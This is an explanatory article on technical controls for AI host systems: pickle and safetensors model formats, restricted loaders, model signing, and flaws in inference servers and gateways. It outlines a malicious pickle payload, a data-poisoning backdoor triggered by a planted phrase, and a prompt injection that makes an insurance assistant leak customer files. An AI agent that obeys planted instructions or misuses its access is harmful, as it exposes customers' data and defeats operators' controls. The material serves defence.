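# Technical controls for AI cyber security: changing the software, hardware, data and network access of the system that runs a model

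## The AI host system, its attackers and the four things that can be changed

Technical controls for AI cyber security are changes to the computer system that runs an AI model, made to reduce what an attacker can do to it or through it. This host system consists of hardware, software, stored data and network connections. The model is mostly a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. People attack host systems as they attack any other server, through stolen passwords and software bugs. They also use attacks that depend on the model, such as planting false material in its training data or hiding instructions in a document it will read.

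### What makes a control technical

The division into four kinds of change comes from *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024), a study that the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from Mindgard, an AI security company. The study collected 45 recommendations from 67 publications and sorted them into technical and general ones. Technical recommendations mainly alter the "software, hardware, data, or network access" of the computer system running the AI to reduce the risk from attacks. General recommendations are conceptual frameworks for setting up company policies, governance, organisational practice or security habits.

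A measure described as "technical" does not necessarily work. Garraghan includes measures documented in a live system, measures shown to be feasible in a laboratory, and measures that an expert only expects to help. Evidence from live systems turned out to be scarce.

He also warns that technical and general recommendations overlap, and he settles doubtful cases by how the source describes the measure. A conceptual approach with technical examples counts as general, and a detailed technical explanation counts as technical. Oddly, this makes a cap on queries per user technical and identity checks before a user reaches the model general, though both are settings on the same machine. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap when they sorted 831 measures from 13 frameworks in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. They put access management under "operational process" rather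 than "technical and security".

It is more useful to classify a control by what it changes on the machine than by the heading a framework gives it. A server that rejects every account key older than thirty days is a technical control, whereas a rule that staff must not share keys changes nothing on the machine.

An operator can change the software by switching to a model file format that cannot carry executable code, the hardware by buying processors that keep memory encrypted, the data by filtering a training set, and the network access by closing all outbound connections except two. Data is on this list because much of what an AI system does depends on its training data, whereas the code determines what ordinary software does. The training data has to be right before the model goes into service. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, lists no defence against a poisoned training set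 after that point, because the weights are frozen and only a costly retraining run would change them.

### One request through the host system

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an AI assistant to summarise the file on a claim and email the summary to the customer.

The client, here a browser, sends the text over the network with a key that identifies the account. A gateway checks the key, counts the account's recent requests and passes the requests it accepts to the inference server, the program that loads the model, receives requests and returns outputs. The server cuts the text into short pieces, groups the request with those of other users so that the hardware stays busy, and keeps intermediate results in a cache. An accelerator chip, usually a GPU, does the arithmetic and holds the model's weights in its own memory. When the server started, it copied the weights from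 disk into the machine's main memory and then to the accelerator over an internal connection called the PCIe bus.

The model first outputs a line, in an agreed format, that names the claim file. The program around the model reads the line, fetches the file from a document store and adds its text to the model's input. The model's next output names a tool, the email program, and gives an address and a message containing the summary. The email program then opens an outbound connection and sends the message out of the host system. A model with tools such as the email program is called an agent.

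At every point on this path an attacker can try to steal something, alter something or stop something.

| Part | Steal | Alter | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The account key, the user's conversation | The request on its way out, the answer on the screen | One user's access |
| Gateway | Many customers' keys, logs of requests | Who may use which model, and how much | Everyone's access, through a flood of requests |
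| Inference server | Prompts and answers of several users | Answers, sometimes with no visible error | The service, through a crash or a hang |
| Weights on the accelerator | The model | The model's behaviour towards every user | The service, through deletion or an overloaded chip |
| Document store | The documents | What the model reads, including planted instructions | Lookups, so that answers lose their basis |
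| Tools | Passwords for email, databases, payments | Records, messages, program code | The work that depends on those tools |
| Outbound connection | Whatever an intruder or agent can send out | Data and software on their way in | Updates and outside services |

The three columns follow a common division in the field. According to the OECD's summary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate privacy, integrity or availability.

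Some cells deserve more worry than others. Attackers can quickly abuse credentials stolen at the gateway. Lee, citing traps set up by the security firm Pillar Security, reports nine minutes between a credential's exposure and its first abuse. The inference server is a concern because its users share so much. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes faults in which one user's request interferes with another's, and faults in which the server keeps running but returns fluent, wrong text. Operators may miss the wrong text because the server hasn't crashed.

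The security of weights in memory depends heavily on the kernel, the core of the operating system. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running models on phones, assumes that an attacker may take over the kernel after the device has started, and could then read or change any page of memory. The design still protects the weights, but not the inputs and outputs of ordinary apps on the phone.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a shift towards the "alter" and "stop" columns. Attackers used to want higher privileges and access to the rest of the network. When the system includes AI, they may be content to slow it down, flood it with false alarms or make it less accurate. The paper adds that, for someone who already has access to the machine, these attacks are often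 easier than the mathematical attacks on models that are common in the academic literature.

Attackers therefore differ mostly in the access they start with. A paying customer can only send queries. A stranger who files an insurance claim can give the model a document to read without having an account. A software supplier can get code onto the server, another tenant of the same cloud machine may share its accelerator, and a technician has physical access to the hardware.

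### The attacks

- Poisoning is tampering with data so that a model that trains on it, or reads it, behaves as the attacker wants. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* compares the effect to changing an application's logic. Often the aim is a backdoor, which lies dormant until a trigger appears: in one experiment that Smith and Ingram describe, a yellow square on a stop sign made the model see a speed limit sign.
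- Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it directly or leave it in a web page or document for the model to find. The insurer's claimant could add a line to an uploaded letter telling the assistant to attach other customers' files.
- Model extraction is building a copy of a model from its answers to many queries. The copy is approximate. NIST (2025) cites work that found exact extraction impossible; what the attacker gets is a different model that performs about as well on the task.
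- Weight theft is copying the weights themselves, and here the copy is perfect. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* rightly keeps it apart from extraction (as "model exfiltration" and "model reverse engineering"), since a cap on queries slows extraction and does nothing against someone who copies a file.
- Leakage of training data covers several ways of learning from a model what it trained on. The attacker may reconstruct a record, such as a face, or only establish that a person's record was in the set. NIST points out that the second can be harmful enough, for example when the set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease.
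- Supply-chain compromise is an attack through something the operator obtains from others: a library, a ready-made model, a dataset, a chip. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a package with the name "torchtriton" to the public index of Python software. A genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, had the same name, and as Smith and Ingram recount, the installer preferred the public index. The impostor sent out usernames, environment variables and files from users' home directories.
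- Ordinary exploitation of software uses a bug in any program on the host system to run code, read memory or crash the machine. It needs no knowledge of AI, though AI software offers fresh openings. A component for arithmetic in LangChain, a framework for connecting models to other programs, contained a flaw that let attackers run arbitrary Python code.

Several of these attacks usually occur together. An intruder may exploit a bug in the gateway to steal weights, or poison a document store to inject a prompt. A control that blocks any one step can therefore be enough to stop the attack.

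### Hashes, signatures and least privilege

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A public formula turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input that gives the same string. With the common formula SHA-256, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The formula works the same way on a weights file of many gigabytes, so an operator can detect even a single changed bit by computing the hash after the download and comparing it with the one the developer published. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share.

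Comparing hashes does not protect against an attacker who controls the download page, because they can replace both the file and its published hash. A digital signature can detect this replacement. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the insurer stored the developer's public key before the attack, its server will not load the swapped weights, because the attacker cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

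Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a file is harmless. A hash of the genuine component would have exposed the fake "torchtriton", because it was a different file. But in March 2026, according to Lee, attackers put credential-stealing software inside builds of LiteLLM, which passes requests on to models, and of the security scanner Trivy. If a project's own release process signs such a build, the signature is valid. Similarly, a model trained on poisoned data has a correct hash.

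Least privilege means giving each program or user only the access its task needs. For example, an assistant that answers questions about orders needs to read the table of orders, so the operator gives it a database account that can only read that table. If a planted instruction makes the assistant issue a command to delete the table, the database rejects the command. ETSI says developers and operators must grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. The assistant can still misuse the access it needs. It can reveal one customer's orders to another unless the operator also restricts the account to the orders of the customer who is asking.

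### Intruders outside, agents inside

The order-table example differs from a stolen password because nobody broke in. The assistant already had a valid account, and somebody's text or the assistant's own error caused it to misuse that account. Security engineers have long worried about dishonest or careless employees, and an agent raises similar concerns but can act faster. When CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced joint guidance on agents with five partner agencies, it named privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and accountability gaps among the risks that agents' autonomy brings. Google's list of risks has a separate entry for "rogue actions".

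One control can often protect against both. Suppose the insurer's server has an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, that lets it open outbound connections only to the company's mail server. An intruder who has reached the weights then cannot upload them to a machine abroad, and an agent that has read a planted instruction cannot post claim files to a stranger's website. The firewall checks the destination against the list, regardless of who wrote the request or why.

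The two tests must still differ because they start with different levels of access. To test the system against outsiders, a tester starts on the open internet with no key, or with an ordinary customer's key, and tries to reach something forbidden. The defender succeeds if the tester can't reach it. A test of what an agent can do starts with the access that the defender tries to prevent in the first test. The tester assumes that the model obeys the attacker completely, lets it use its real passwords and all its real tools, and measures the resulting damage.

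The insurer's allowlist could do well in the test from outside but badly in the test from inside. Hundreds of gigabytes of weights would take a long time to send through a mail server, but a claim file fits into one message, and the allowlist includes the mail server because the agent's job is to send mail. To stop the agent from leaking the file, the operator needs a narrower rule, such as one that lets the agent write only to the address on the claim. A file can also leak without an attacker if the agent confuses two customers with the same surname, so the tests from inside must include ordinary tasks that go wrong as well as hostile ones. An operator can also have the opposite problem if it confines an agent tightly but leaves the inference server open to the internet with a known bug.

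## Safe model files: formats, scanning and signatures

Teams that run large models usually get them from another team. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, gives this as a main reason to worry about model files. Often the team downloads the weights from a public collection such as Hugging Face, the largest one, and the inference server opens the file. With some file formats, opening the file runs code chosen by the file's maker, with all the access that the server has. An attacker who can get such a file onto the server can therefore run code there without stealing a password or exploiting a bug.

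### How a pickle file runs code

Python, the main language of AI software, has a built-in module called pickle for saving objects to disk. An object can contain other objects of almost any kind, so pickle saves a list of instructions for rebuilding it instead of using a fixed layout. To load the file, Python carries out the instructions one by one on a small virtual machine, which keeps its intermediate results on a stack.

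One kind of instruction imports a Python function by name, and another calls it. Programmers need both for honest purposes. A class of objects can specify a function that restores them, for example one that reads numbers from disk and arranges them as a tensor, a block of numbers that forms one part of a model. Pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the file, and the loader later calls the function without checking whether it has anything to do with models. A malicious file can therefore contain these steps:

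1. Import `os.system`, a function that passes commands to the operating system, and put it on the stack.
2. Put a piece of text on the stack, namely a command that downloads the attacker's program and starts it.
3. Call the function with the text as its argument.
4. Rebuild the genuine model, so that the user notices nothing.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have stolen credentials, collected details of the victim's machine and opened connections that let the attacker run commands on it. One survey cited in the paper found that the rate of malicious uploads had grown fivefold in a year. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others using the same weakness were still being found a year later.

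### The safetensors layout

Hugging Face released a format called safetensors in September 2022 to store weights without any instructions. docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the documentation of the software that reads and writes these files, describes the layout. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which comes next and is written in JSON, a common text notation for structured data. The header lists each tensor's name, number type and dimensions, and where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

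An entry in the header might read `"layer1": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [1, 16, 256], "data_offsets": [0, 8192]}`. F16 means each number takes two bytes. The tensor has 1 × 16 × 256 = 4,096 numbers, so it needs 8,192 bytes, which matches the offsets. The loader does the same calculation and rejects the file if the size doesn't match. According to docs.rs, it also rejects a file if the tensors don't cover every byte of the data section, so nobody can append a hidden payload after them. The header can't exceed 100 megabytes.

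This layout has no way to specify a function, and the loader has no instruction for calling one. A malicious safetensors file could still harm the server through a bug in the loader, but the loader is simple enough to check thoroughly, and Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure after independent audits. The format also lets a program read single tensors straight from disk without unpacking the whole file.

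The file holds only numbers, so the code that combines them has to come from somewhere else. For well-known model designs, it comes with the library the operator already uses. For a new design, the publisher may put Python files in the same repository as the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, executes those files if the user turns on a setting named `trust_remote_code`, and they can then do anything a pickle file can.

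The repository may also contain a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of three families of language models, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, that included a pickle file recording the training settings. The developers had published the originals as safetensors. An operator who checks only the format of the weights would miss the pickle file.

### How much pickle remains

Between January 2023 and March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month ten times, identifying model formats by file extension. In the last survey, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model. About 21% of models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

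People downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month, and the number was rising. Repositories that offered both formats had another 1.7 billion downloads, but that figure is weaker evidence of danger because it does not show which format people opened.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on the company's site. In April 2026 the company handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, and the safetensors and PyTorch teams are working on using the format inside PyTorch itself. That would matter a great deal, because PyTorch is the reason many pickle files exist. Its save function still writes pickle by default, according to the *Serialization semantics* page of PyTorch's documentation. Even if that default changed completely, the old files would stay in circulation,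 and Kellas and colleagues expect the formats to coexist.

### Restricted loading

A restricted loader still carries out the instructions in a pickle file but refuses to import or call any function that is not on an allowlist. PyTorch has had one since version 1.13, released in November 2022, as the `weights_only` option.

The approach suits PyTorch because its files already keep most of the numbers apart from the instructions. The save function writes an archive containing a small pickle file that describes the objects and separate files that hold the numbers. Developers usually save a "state dict", a table that links each tensor's name to its contents, and the loader needs only a few functions to rebuild one. With the option on, the loader checks every name that the pickle file requests against its own short list. It imports nothing new and stops with an error at the first name not on the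 list. The list does not include `os.system`, so the malicious file described above fails at its first step.

For about two years the option was off by default, so it helped only people who knew to turn it on. PyTorch announced in version 2.4 that it would turn the option on by default, and did so in version 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on the project's developer forum, illustrated the danger with the case of an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The intern had attacked training on a large cluster by planting code in checkpoints, the copies of a model that a training program saves as it runs. These were the company's own files, so even an operator that never downloads a stranger's model can need restricted loading.

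The stricter default stops some harmless files from loading. These include models saved as complete Python objects and many files that contain arrays from NumPy, a library for numerical work. The user can add the missing functions to the allowlist or turn the option off. PyTorch's error message gives instructions for both methods, with a warning to use them only if the user trusts the file's source.

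Kellas and colleagues tried to analyse the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and succeeded with 1,426. In 15.4% of those, at least one model needed a function that the standard list does not include. Many of the missing functions belonged to well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. The affected repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month.

Some library authors respond by turning the protection off for all their users. For example, the loading function in flair, a text-analysis library, uses the unrestricted loader without the user asking for it. An operator can override this by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which makes every call to PyTorch's load function use the restricted loader. The flair models then fail to load until the operator has reviewed the functions they need.

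The restricted loader has also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that in PyTorch up to version 2.5.1, a file prepared by an attacker could run the attacker's commands even with `weights_only` on. The flaw's severity score is 9.3 out of 10. The person who discovered it pointed out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had treated the option as safe. Careful users who had turned it on by hand were therefore the most exposed to a false sense of security.

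Version 2.6.0, which turned the option on by default, also contained the fix. Fedora's developers, who maintain a version of Linux, adapted the fix for PyTorch 2.5.1 in December 2025. Their patch makes the restricted loader refuse files in an old archive format, which suggests that at least part of the problem was in code that PyTorch had kept to support old files.

Old model files have weakened the protection in another library, Keras, in much the same way. Keras models can contain "Lambda layers", which are small custom Python functions inside the model, and loading them can run hostile code. Later versions of Keras have a safe mode to prevent this, but Smith and Ingram report that Keras uses its old, vulnerable code when the model file comes from version 2.12 or earlier. An attacker can trigger this by creating the file with one of those versions.

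A second flaw in PyTorch's option became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a file could apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to another kind of object, or declare a count of numbers that did not match the data in the archive. Either could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps let the attacker run code. An allowlist of functions does not prevent this, because the attack need not call a forbidden function.

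PyTorch fixed this flaw in version 2.10.0, but operators often run the version that came with their system. The Linux distribution Debian lists the PyTorch packages in two of its releases as vulnerable on its tracking page for the flaw, *CVE-2026-24747*. PyTorch acknowledges in its documentation that memory corruption may still be possible with the option on, and that the option does not protect against files made to crash or stall the loader. The project's security policy, reproduced in Debian's *SECURITY.md*, therefore advises people to run untrusted models in a sandbox.

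### Scanning

Scanning happens earlier, usually on the site that distributes models. When somebody uploads a pickle file, a scanner lists the functions the file would import, without running the file, and compares them with a denylist of dangerous ones. Hugging Face shows the result on the model's page. Scanning protects people who have never heard of pickle, and a harmless model with unusual functions still loads.

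A denylist catches only the attacks that its developers anticipated. Python offers many ways to run a command or fetch a file, and an attacker needs only one that is missing from the list. The attacker can also test a file against a public scanner before uploading it. Scanners have bugs as well. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that the security firm JFrog had found flaws in a pickle scanner that let malicious files pass as safe.

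Scanners can also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner marks several imports as suspicious in a flair model with over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues reviewed the model's operations by hand, compared them with flair's source code and found nothing wrong. Few users will do that work, and those who download the model despite the warning and see no harm may well ignore the next one.

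### How scanners and restricted loaders compare

Kellas and colleagues built a restricted loader, PickleBall, that replaces PyTorch's single list with a separate one for each library. Before anyone loads a model, PickleBall analyses the source code of the library that produced it. It starts from the definition of the model's class, finds every type of object that such a model should contain, and collects the functions needed to rebuild those objects. The loader then lets a file import only the names on one list, which has about 770 to 1,800 entries depending on the library, and call only the functions on a second list, which has just over 60.

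Source code doesn't show every part of a Python object, because a program can add parts while it runs. When a file imports an unlisted name, PickleBall therefore keeps loading and substitutes an inert placeholder, which raises an error only if something tries to use it. Twelve of the flair models loaded successfully despite these gaps, because the missing parts were leftover training records that the finished models never used.

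The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Scanners had caught 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. They compared PickleBall with PyTorch's option and two scanners: ModelScan, which reads the file, and ModelTracer, which loads the file and monitors the resulting requests to the operating system.

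| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Benign models rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist of functions | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Denylist of system calls | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | One allowlist for all models | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

(The figure of 16 for ModelScan is from the paper's results table. Elsewhere the text gives it no false alarms at all.)

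The scanners missed models mainly because their denylists were incomplete. Five of the nine models that got past ModelScan used dangerous functions missing from its denylist, and three fetched their harmful part from a second file while loading. ModelTracer raises an alarm for four system calls, which start programs, open network connections or change file permissions. It does not flag file reads or writes, so it would miss a model that read a file of passwords.

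The scanners probably miss more than this in real use. Nearly all the malicious models were included in the test because some scanner had already caught them, which leaves out the ones that nobody has noticed.

The rejection rates depend heavily on which libraries are included. All 95 models that PyTorch's option blocked came from four libraries, and the option loaded every model from the other twelve. The 15.4% from the survey of popular repositories is a better guide to what an operator would encounter. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 involve two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Most of those 44 occurred because the model files and the library used different names for the same function.

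PickleBall adds little delay. Building a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and loading a model took a median of 1.75% longer. But operators cannot yet simply install it, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked. They also have not ruled out an attack that combines permitted functions in a harmful way. They know of no such attack and leave the question to further research.

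Based on these results, a scanner is useful for cleaning up a public collection, where it can remove many bad files before anyone downloads them, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to load on a server that holds customers' data. An operator who needs a model that the restricted loader blocks can open the model once on an isolated machine, save its weights as safetensors and move only the new file to the server. This is safer than switching the loader off.

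### Signing a model

Restricted loaders and scanners examine a file's contents, but only a signature can show whether the file is the one the developer published. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program for signing models of any format and size. OpenSSF spent a year developing it with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. A written specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, followed in June 2025.

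A large model is usually a folder with many files, so the program signs a list of them:

1. It computes a hash of every file in the folder and writes a manifest, which, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, pairs the path of each file with its hash.
2. The publisher signs the manifest, and the signature travels with the model.
3. Before loading the model, the operator's server computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
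4. The server checks that the signature is valid and that it belongs to the expected publisher.

The manifest covers the whole folder, so the signature also protects the settings and any Python files beside the weights. The publisher's custom code still runs, as it does with safetensors alone, but an intruder can no longer alter it unnoticed. The server should also refuse files that the manifest doesn't list, or the intruder could add one.

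A publisher can sign a model file with a long-lived secret key, but has to guard it for years because anyone who steals it can sign in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for such a key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a newly made key to that account. The publisher's computer signs the file with the key and then deletes it. Sigstore records the signing in a public log, which the publisher can monitor for signatures that someone else has made with the account.

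Anybody can open an account and use it to produce a valid signature. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore has the user specify the expected signer's identity and the login service that verifies it. If an operator accepted any valid signature, an attacker could replace the model, sign the replacement under their own name and pass the check.

The timing of the signature check also matters. Sharif, in a draft for an internet standard, notes that encrypting web connections protects a model during the download but not afterwards. A signature check straight after the download has a similar limit, since the file may then sit on a disk for months, where an intruder can change it. Checking at every load detects such changes but takes time. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 200-gigabyte model takes more than three minutes, which is acceptable when a server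 starts once a week but annoying when an operator starts new servers all day to meet demand.

Model publishers have been the first to adopt signing. OpenSSF (2025) thanked contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others, when it announced the specification. NVIDIA has signed all the models that it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025, still labels the software "alpha". Signatures only help if someone checks them, and neither PyTorch's load function nor the safetensors loader does, so operators have to add that step themselves.

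### A signed model with a backdoor

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example wants a model to sort claim letters into routine ones, which the insurer pays automatically, and doubtful ones, which an employee reads. It picks a model from a well-regarded developer that trained the model partly on letters from an outside supplier. An attacker had added letters to the supplier's collection, all containing the phrase "as discussed with the garage on Tuesday" and labelled "routine". The model sorts ordinary letters correctly, but it treats any letter with that phrase as routine.

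The developer doesn't know about this. It saves the weights as safetensors, creates the manifest and signs it with its company account. When the insurer checks the file, the sizes in the header match the data. A scanner finds no dangerous functions because the file contains no functions. The hashes match the manifest, and the signature is valid and comes from the account the insurer expected. The server loads the model. A week later the attacker claims for repairs to a car that doesn't exist, mentions the garage and Tuesday, and gets paid.

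All of these checks worked as designed. The signature shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the backdoor was already in the weights when the developer signed. Sharif makes the same point about Sigstore signatures, which cover the stored files but not where the training data came from.

Compression illustrates the limit of a signature. Operators often quantise a model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which this rounding triggered a backdoor's malicious behaviour. Testing the signed original might not expose such a backdoor. Quantising also changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches it and the insurer has to sign the new version itself. The new signature can reveal later tampering, but not a backdoor that was already in the weights when the insurer signed them.

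The developer's signature does become useful once somebody discovers the backdoor. The developer can publish the hashes of the bad version, and the insurer can search its servers for files that match. The insurer will have to trace its quantised copies through its own records, because quantising a file changes its hash.

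## Flaws in the software that serves the model

Even a harmless, correctly signed model file runs inside programs that other people wrote, and those programs have ordinary bugs. They include inference servers such as vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton, agent frameworks that connect a model to its tools, and gateways such as LiteLLM, which many companies use to give their programs one address for many models and to track spending.

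A bug in the software that serves a model can do more damage than a similar bug elsewhere because that software holds so much sensitive data in one place. The inference server holds the weights in memory, next to the prompts and answers of everyone using it. The gateway stores a key for each outside model service that the company pays for. The security company Wiz found a way to take over Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. According to its report, *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, an attacker could steal models, intercept users' data, change the answers and attack the rest of the network.

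### Unsafe messages between server processes

An inference server often consists of several processes, sometimes on several machines, that send each other messages. Many servers send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ. In its Python version, the function `recv_pyobj` receives a message and rebuilds a Python object from it with pickle, the module that makes some model files dangerous. If a server calls this function without first checking who sent the message, anyone who can send a message to that connection can run code on the server.

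Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, reports that the company found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in several inference servers. None of them checked the sender. Developers had copied the code between projects, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular server, begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular reused code from both in its Max Server.

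The maintainers chose different fixes. Meta replaced pickle with JSON and Modular replaced it with msgpack, a compact data format, so their messages no longer contain instructions. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. NVIDIA kept pickle in its TensorRT-LLM server but added a check called HMAC, in which the sender computes a code from the message and a shared secret key, and the receiver discards messages with a wrong code. This blocks messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker who steals the key from one process can still send hostile pickle to the others.

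When Oligo Security published its findings, Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. That number includes any program that uses ZeroMQ, and Oligo claims only that some clearly belonged to working inference servers.

### A leaked name in Triton

Triton runs Python models in a helper process. The main process and the helper exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write, and the region's name is supposed to stay private. Wiz found that an attacker without an account could get in as follows:

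1. The attacker sends an oversized request. Triton returns an error message that contains the region's full name.
2. Triton lets users register shared memory of their own, which saves sending large inputs over the network. The attacker registers the leaked name, and Triton does not check whether the region belongs to a user.
3. The attacker's ordinary requests can now read and change the helper's private memory. By corrupting the data structures there, the attacker may be able to make the server run code.

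The company withheld the details of the last step. It reported the flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix in version 25.07 on 4 August. Operators who had never deployed a Python model may have needed the fix too, because several of Triton's other components use the same helper.

Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write* (2025) describes a separate flaw in how Triton processes these internal messages, which other researchers found through a hacking contest. Exploiting it also required no login, and combined with other flaws it could give an attacker full control of the machine.

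### How attackers published their own LiteLLM

The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 began with Trivy, the security scanner that attackers compromised the same month. Trend Micro (2026) reports that an attacker stole an access token from Trivy's automated build system in late February. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen the new ones. On 19 March, attackers used credentials that still worked to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy component to malicious code.

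LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a fixed version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, give two further causes: all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. They believe the malicious Trivy read the passwords during a scan, but Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes the exact machine and route as unconfirmed.

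On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 also had a `.pth` file, which Python processes whenever it starts, so the code ran even if no program loaded LiteLLM. The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it was running in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together to run containers, it tried to install a backdoor on every machine.

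FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains how the company, which builds AI research tools, discovered the attack. A plugin in a code editor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware started a new Python process, which read the `.pth` file and started another, and this repeated until the machine crashed. The repetition was a bug in the malware, and a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

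Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, relays a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the index, so its figures are probably the best available. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, however, because one build machine may download a package many times a day.

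LiteLLM then separated its build steps, moved towards short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its container images. But LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. A rule to install only releases from the pipeline would have blocked the malicious packages in March, when the attackers bypassed the pipeline, but not the one in October.

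### What each control would have done

| Control | Unsafe messages | Triton | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of components | Finds affected servers by name, misses copied code | Finds servers older than 25.07 | Finds machines with the two bad versions |
| Versions pinned by hash | Keeps the flaw until someone updates | Keeps the flaw until someone updates | Blocks the attack if the pin is older |
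| Restricted library loading | Blocks the attack if it covers incoming messages | Little effect | Blocks the attack only if it checks hashes |
| Automated scanning | Finds flaws with a public record | Finds the flaw from August 2025 | Finds the packages after someone reports them |
| Fast patching | Removes the flaw where a full fix exists | Removes the flaw from August 2025 | Installs the malware |
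| Removing unused interfaces | Blocks outsiders if the connection is private | Blocks the attack if users cannot register memory | No effect |

#### Inventories

A tool makes an inventory, also called a software bill of materials, by scanning each machine and container image and recording every package, its version, its hash and which other package required it. The last item matters because people often don't know they have a package that was installed only because another one required it. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have allowed the malicious versions to be installed. The count includes only packages that required LiteLLM directly, but a package that required one of those 2,337 could also bring it in.

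If the insurer from the earlier examples lists only its production servers, it will miss the laptop where a plugin installed LiteLLM and the build machine that runs Trivy. Even a complete inventory doesn't show copied code. It would list SGLang but not the file in it adapted from vLLM, so a warning about vLLM would not prompt anyone to check SGLang.

#### Pinning

A developer pins dependencies by choosing the versions once and writing them, with their hashes, to a lock file. Each later installation stops if a download's hash does not match the one in the file. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records versions without hashes, so its output does not allow this check.

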